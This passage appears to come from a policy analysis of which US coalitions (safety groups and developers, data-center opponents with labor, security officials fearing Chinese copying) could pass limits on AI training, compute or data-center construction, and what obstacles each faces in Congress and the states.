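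The draft is better evidence than an essay of what Anthropic wanted from Congress, because the company was giving it to lawmakers. It counts against the view that Anthropic consistently asks for strong limits on itself. Amodei's November essay, in which he asked for a power to block internal training, supports that view. The sequence also suggests that safety groups have some influence over the company, though Amodei may have planned the essay anyway.

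The coalition could probably agree on the SAFE AI Act if CAISI used its power to limit capabilities. The coalition might accept a common ceiling on compute if the law gave developers several years' notice, so that existing contracts could run out. But safety groups that expect dangerous AI soon would object to a long delay, and developers would have more reason to leave the coalition once CAISI proposed a specific ceiling. Even with every Democrat's vote, the coalition still needs four Republican senators and Trump's signature. In the House, Maloy's support gives it one Republican.

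### Data-center opponents with labor and populists

Residents fighting data centers, unions outside construction and populists in both parties could most easily agree on a moratorium or a cap on chips, because either would stop construction that voters can see. Many of them would gain little from a cap on training. Sanders is the obvious leader in Congress, and supporters could choose between his two proposals, one to stop data center construction and the other to ban superintelligence.

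The building trades would oppose a moratorium from the start, as the plumbers' union did when Frank Pallone backed one. Some Democrats would side with them, particularly those whose districts depend on data centers for jobs or tax revenue. Republican populists who want towns to decide for themselves might withdraw their support if the bill created a new federal department.

In Congress, this coalition would need 60 senators, and it would probably lose several Democrats before winning over any Republicans. Because Trump opposes a slowdown, it would also need a veto-proof majority. Its prospects are better in the states. Maine's legislature passed a pause that lacked only the governor's signature, and New York's governor imposed a ban by order. State measures like these would raise costs and move projects, but many more states would have to adopt them to create a binding national limit.

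### Security officials with leaders who fear copying

Intelligence officials, China hawks in Congress and developers that accuse Chinese labs of copying them could form the third coalition. It has the best chance of persuading Trump, who already lets his intelligence director run the AI task force. Its members could argue that slower growth would protect an American lead, so they wouldn't have to ask Trump to accept a smaller one.

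Some Republicans support cooperation on AI security. In July, members of both parties introduced a bill to help companies and the government share information about threats to AI systems. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) lists 11 sponsors and cosponsors, seven of them Republicans. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump, endorsed the bill, as did the Center for AI Safety. But sharing information places little burden on a developer, and only one of the seven Republicans, Jim Banks, is a senator.

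The coalition might accept a common ceiling that rose automatically if China came too close, together with strict chip controls and better protection against theft. It could also support a rule that no developer may train a much larger model until it can keep the trained parameters safe. This would delay companies with poor security but might not slow a well-protected leader.

Officials who fear copying have more reason to want secrecy than to want slower training. If a developer kept its best model private, Chinese labs couldn't distill it, and the Pentagon could still use it. Officials might therefore restrict releases and let training continue at full speed. AI Futures Project's point about theft is an argument against relying on secrecy alone, because a private model is still worth stealing. But officials who thought they could stop the theft would have little reason to slow training.

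While it holds together, this coalition could seek a limit through an executive order or a purchasing rule, which would need only Trump's signature. A lasting cap would need an act of Congress, which with Trump's support would probably attract the four Republican senators Democrats need. Officials who want better models for defense would be the first to leave the coalition if a cap delayed those models, and Nvidia would encourage them to do so. A Chinese model that matched the best American one would also weaken the case for protecting a lead.
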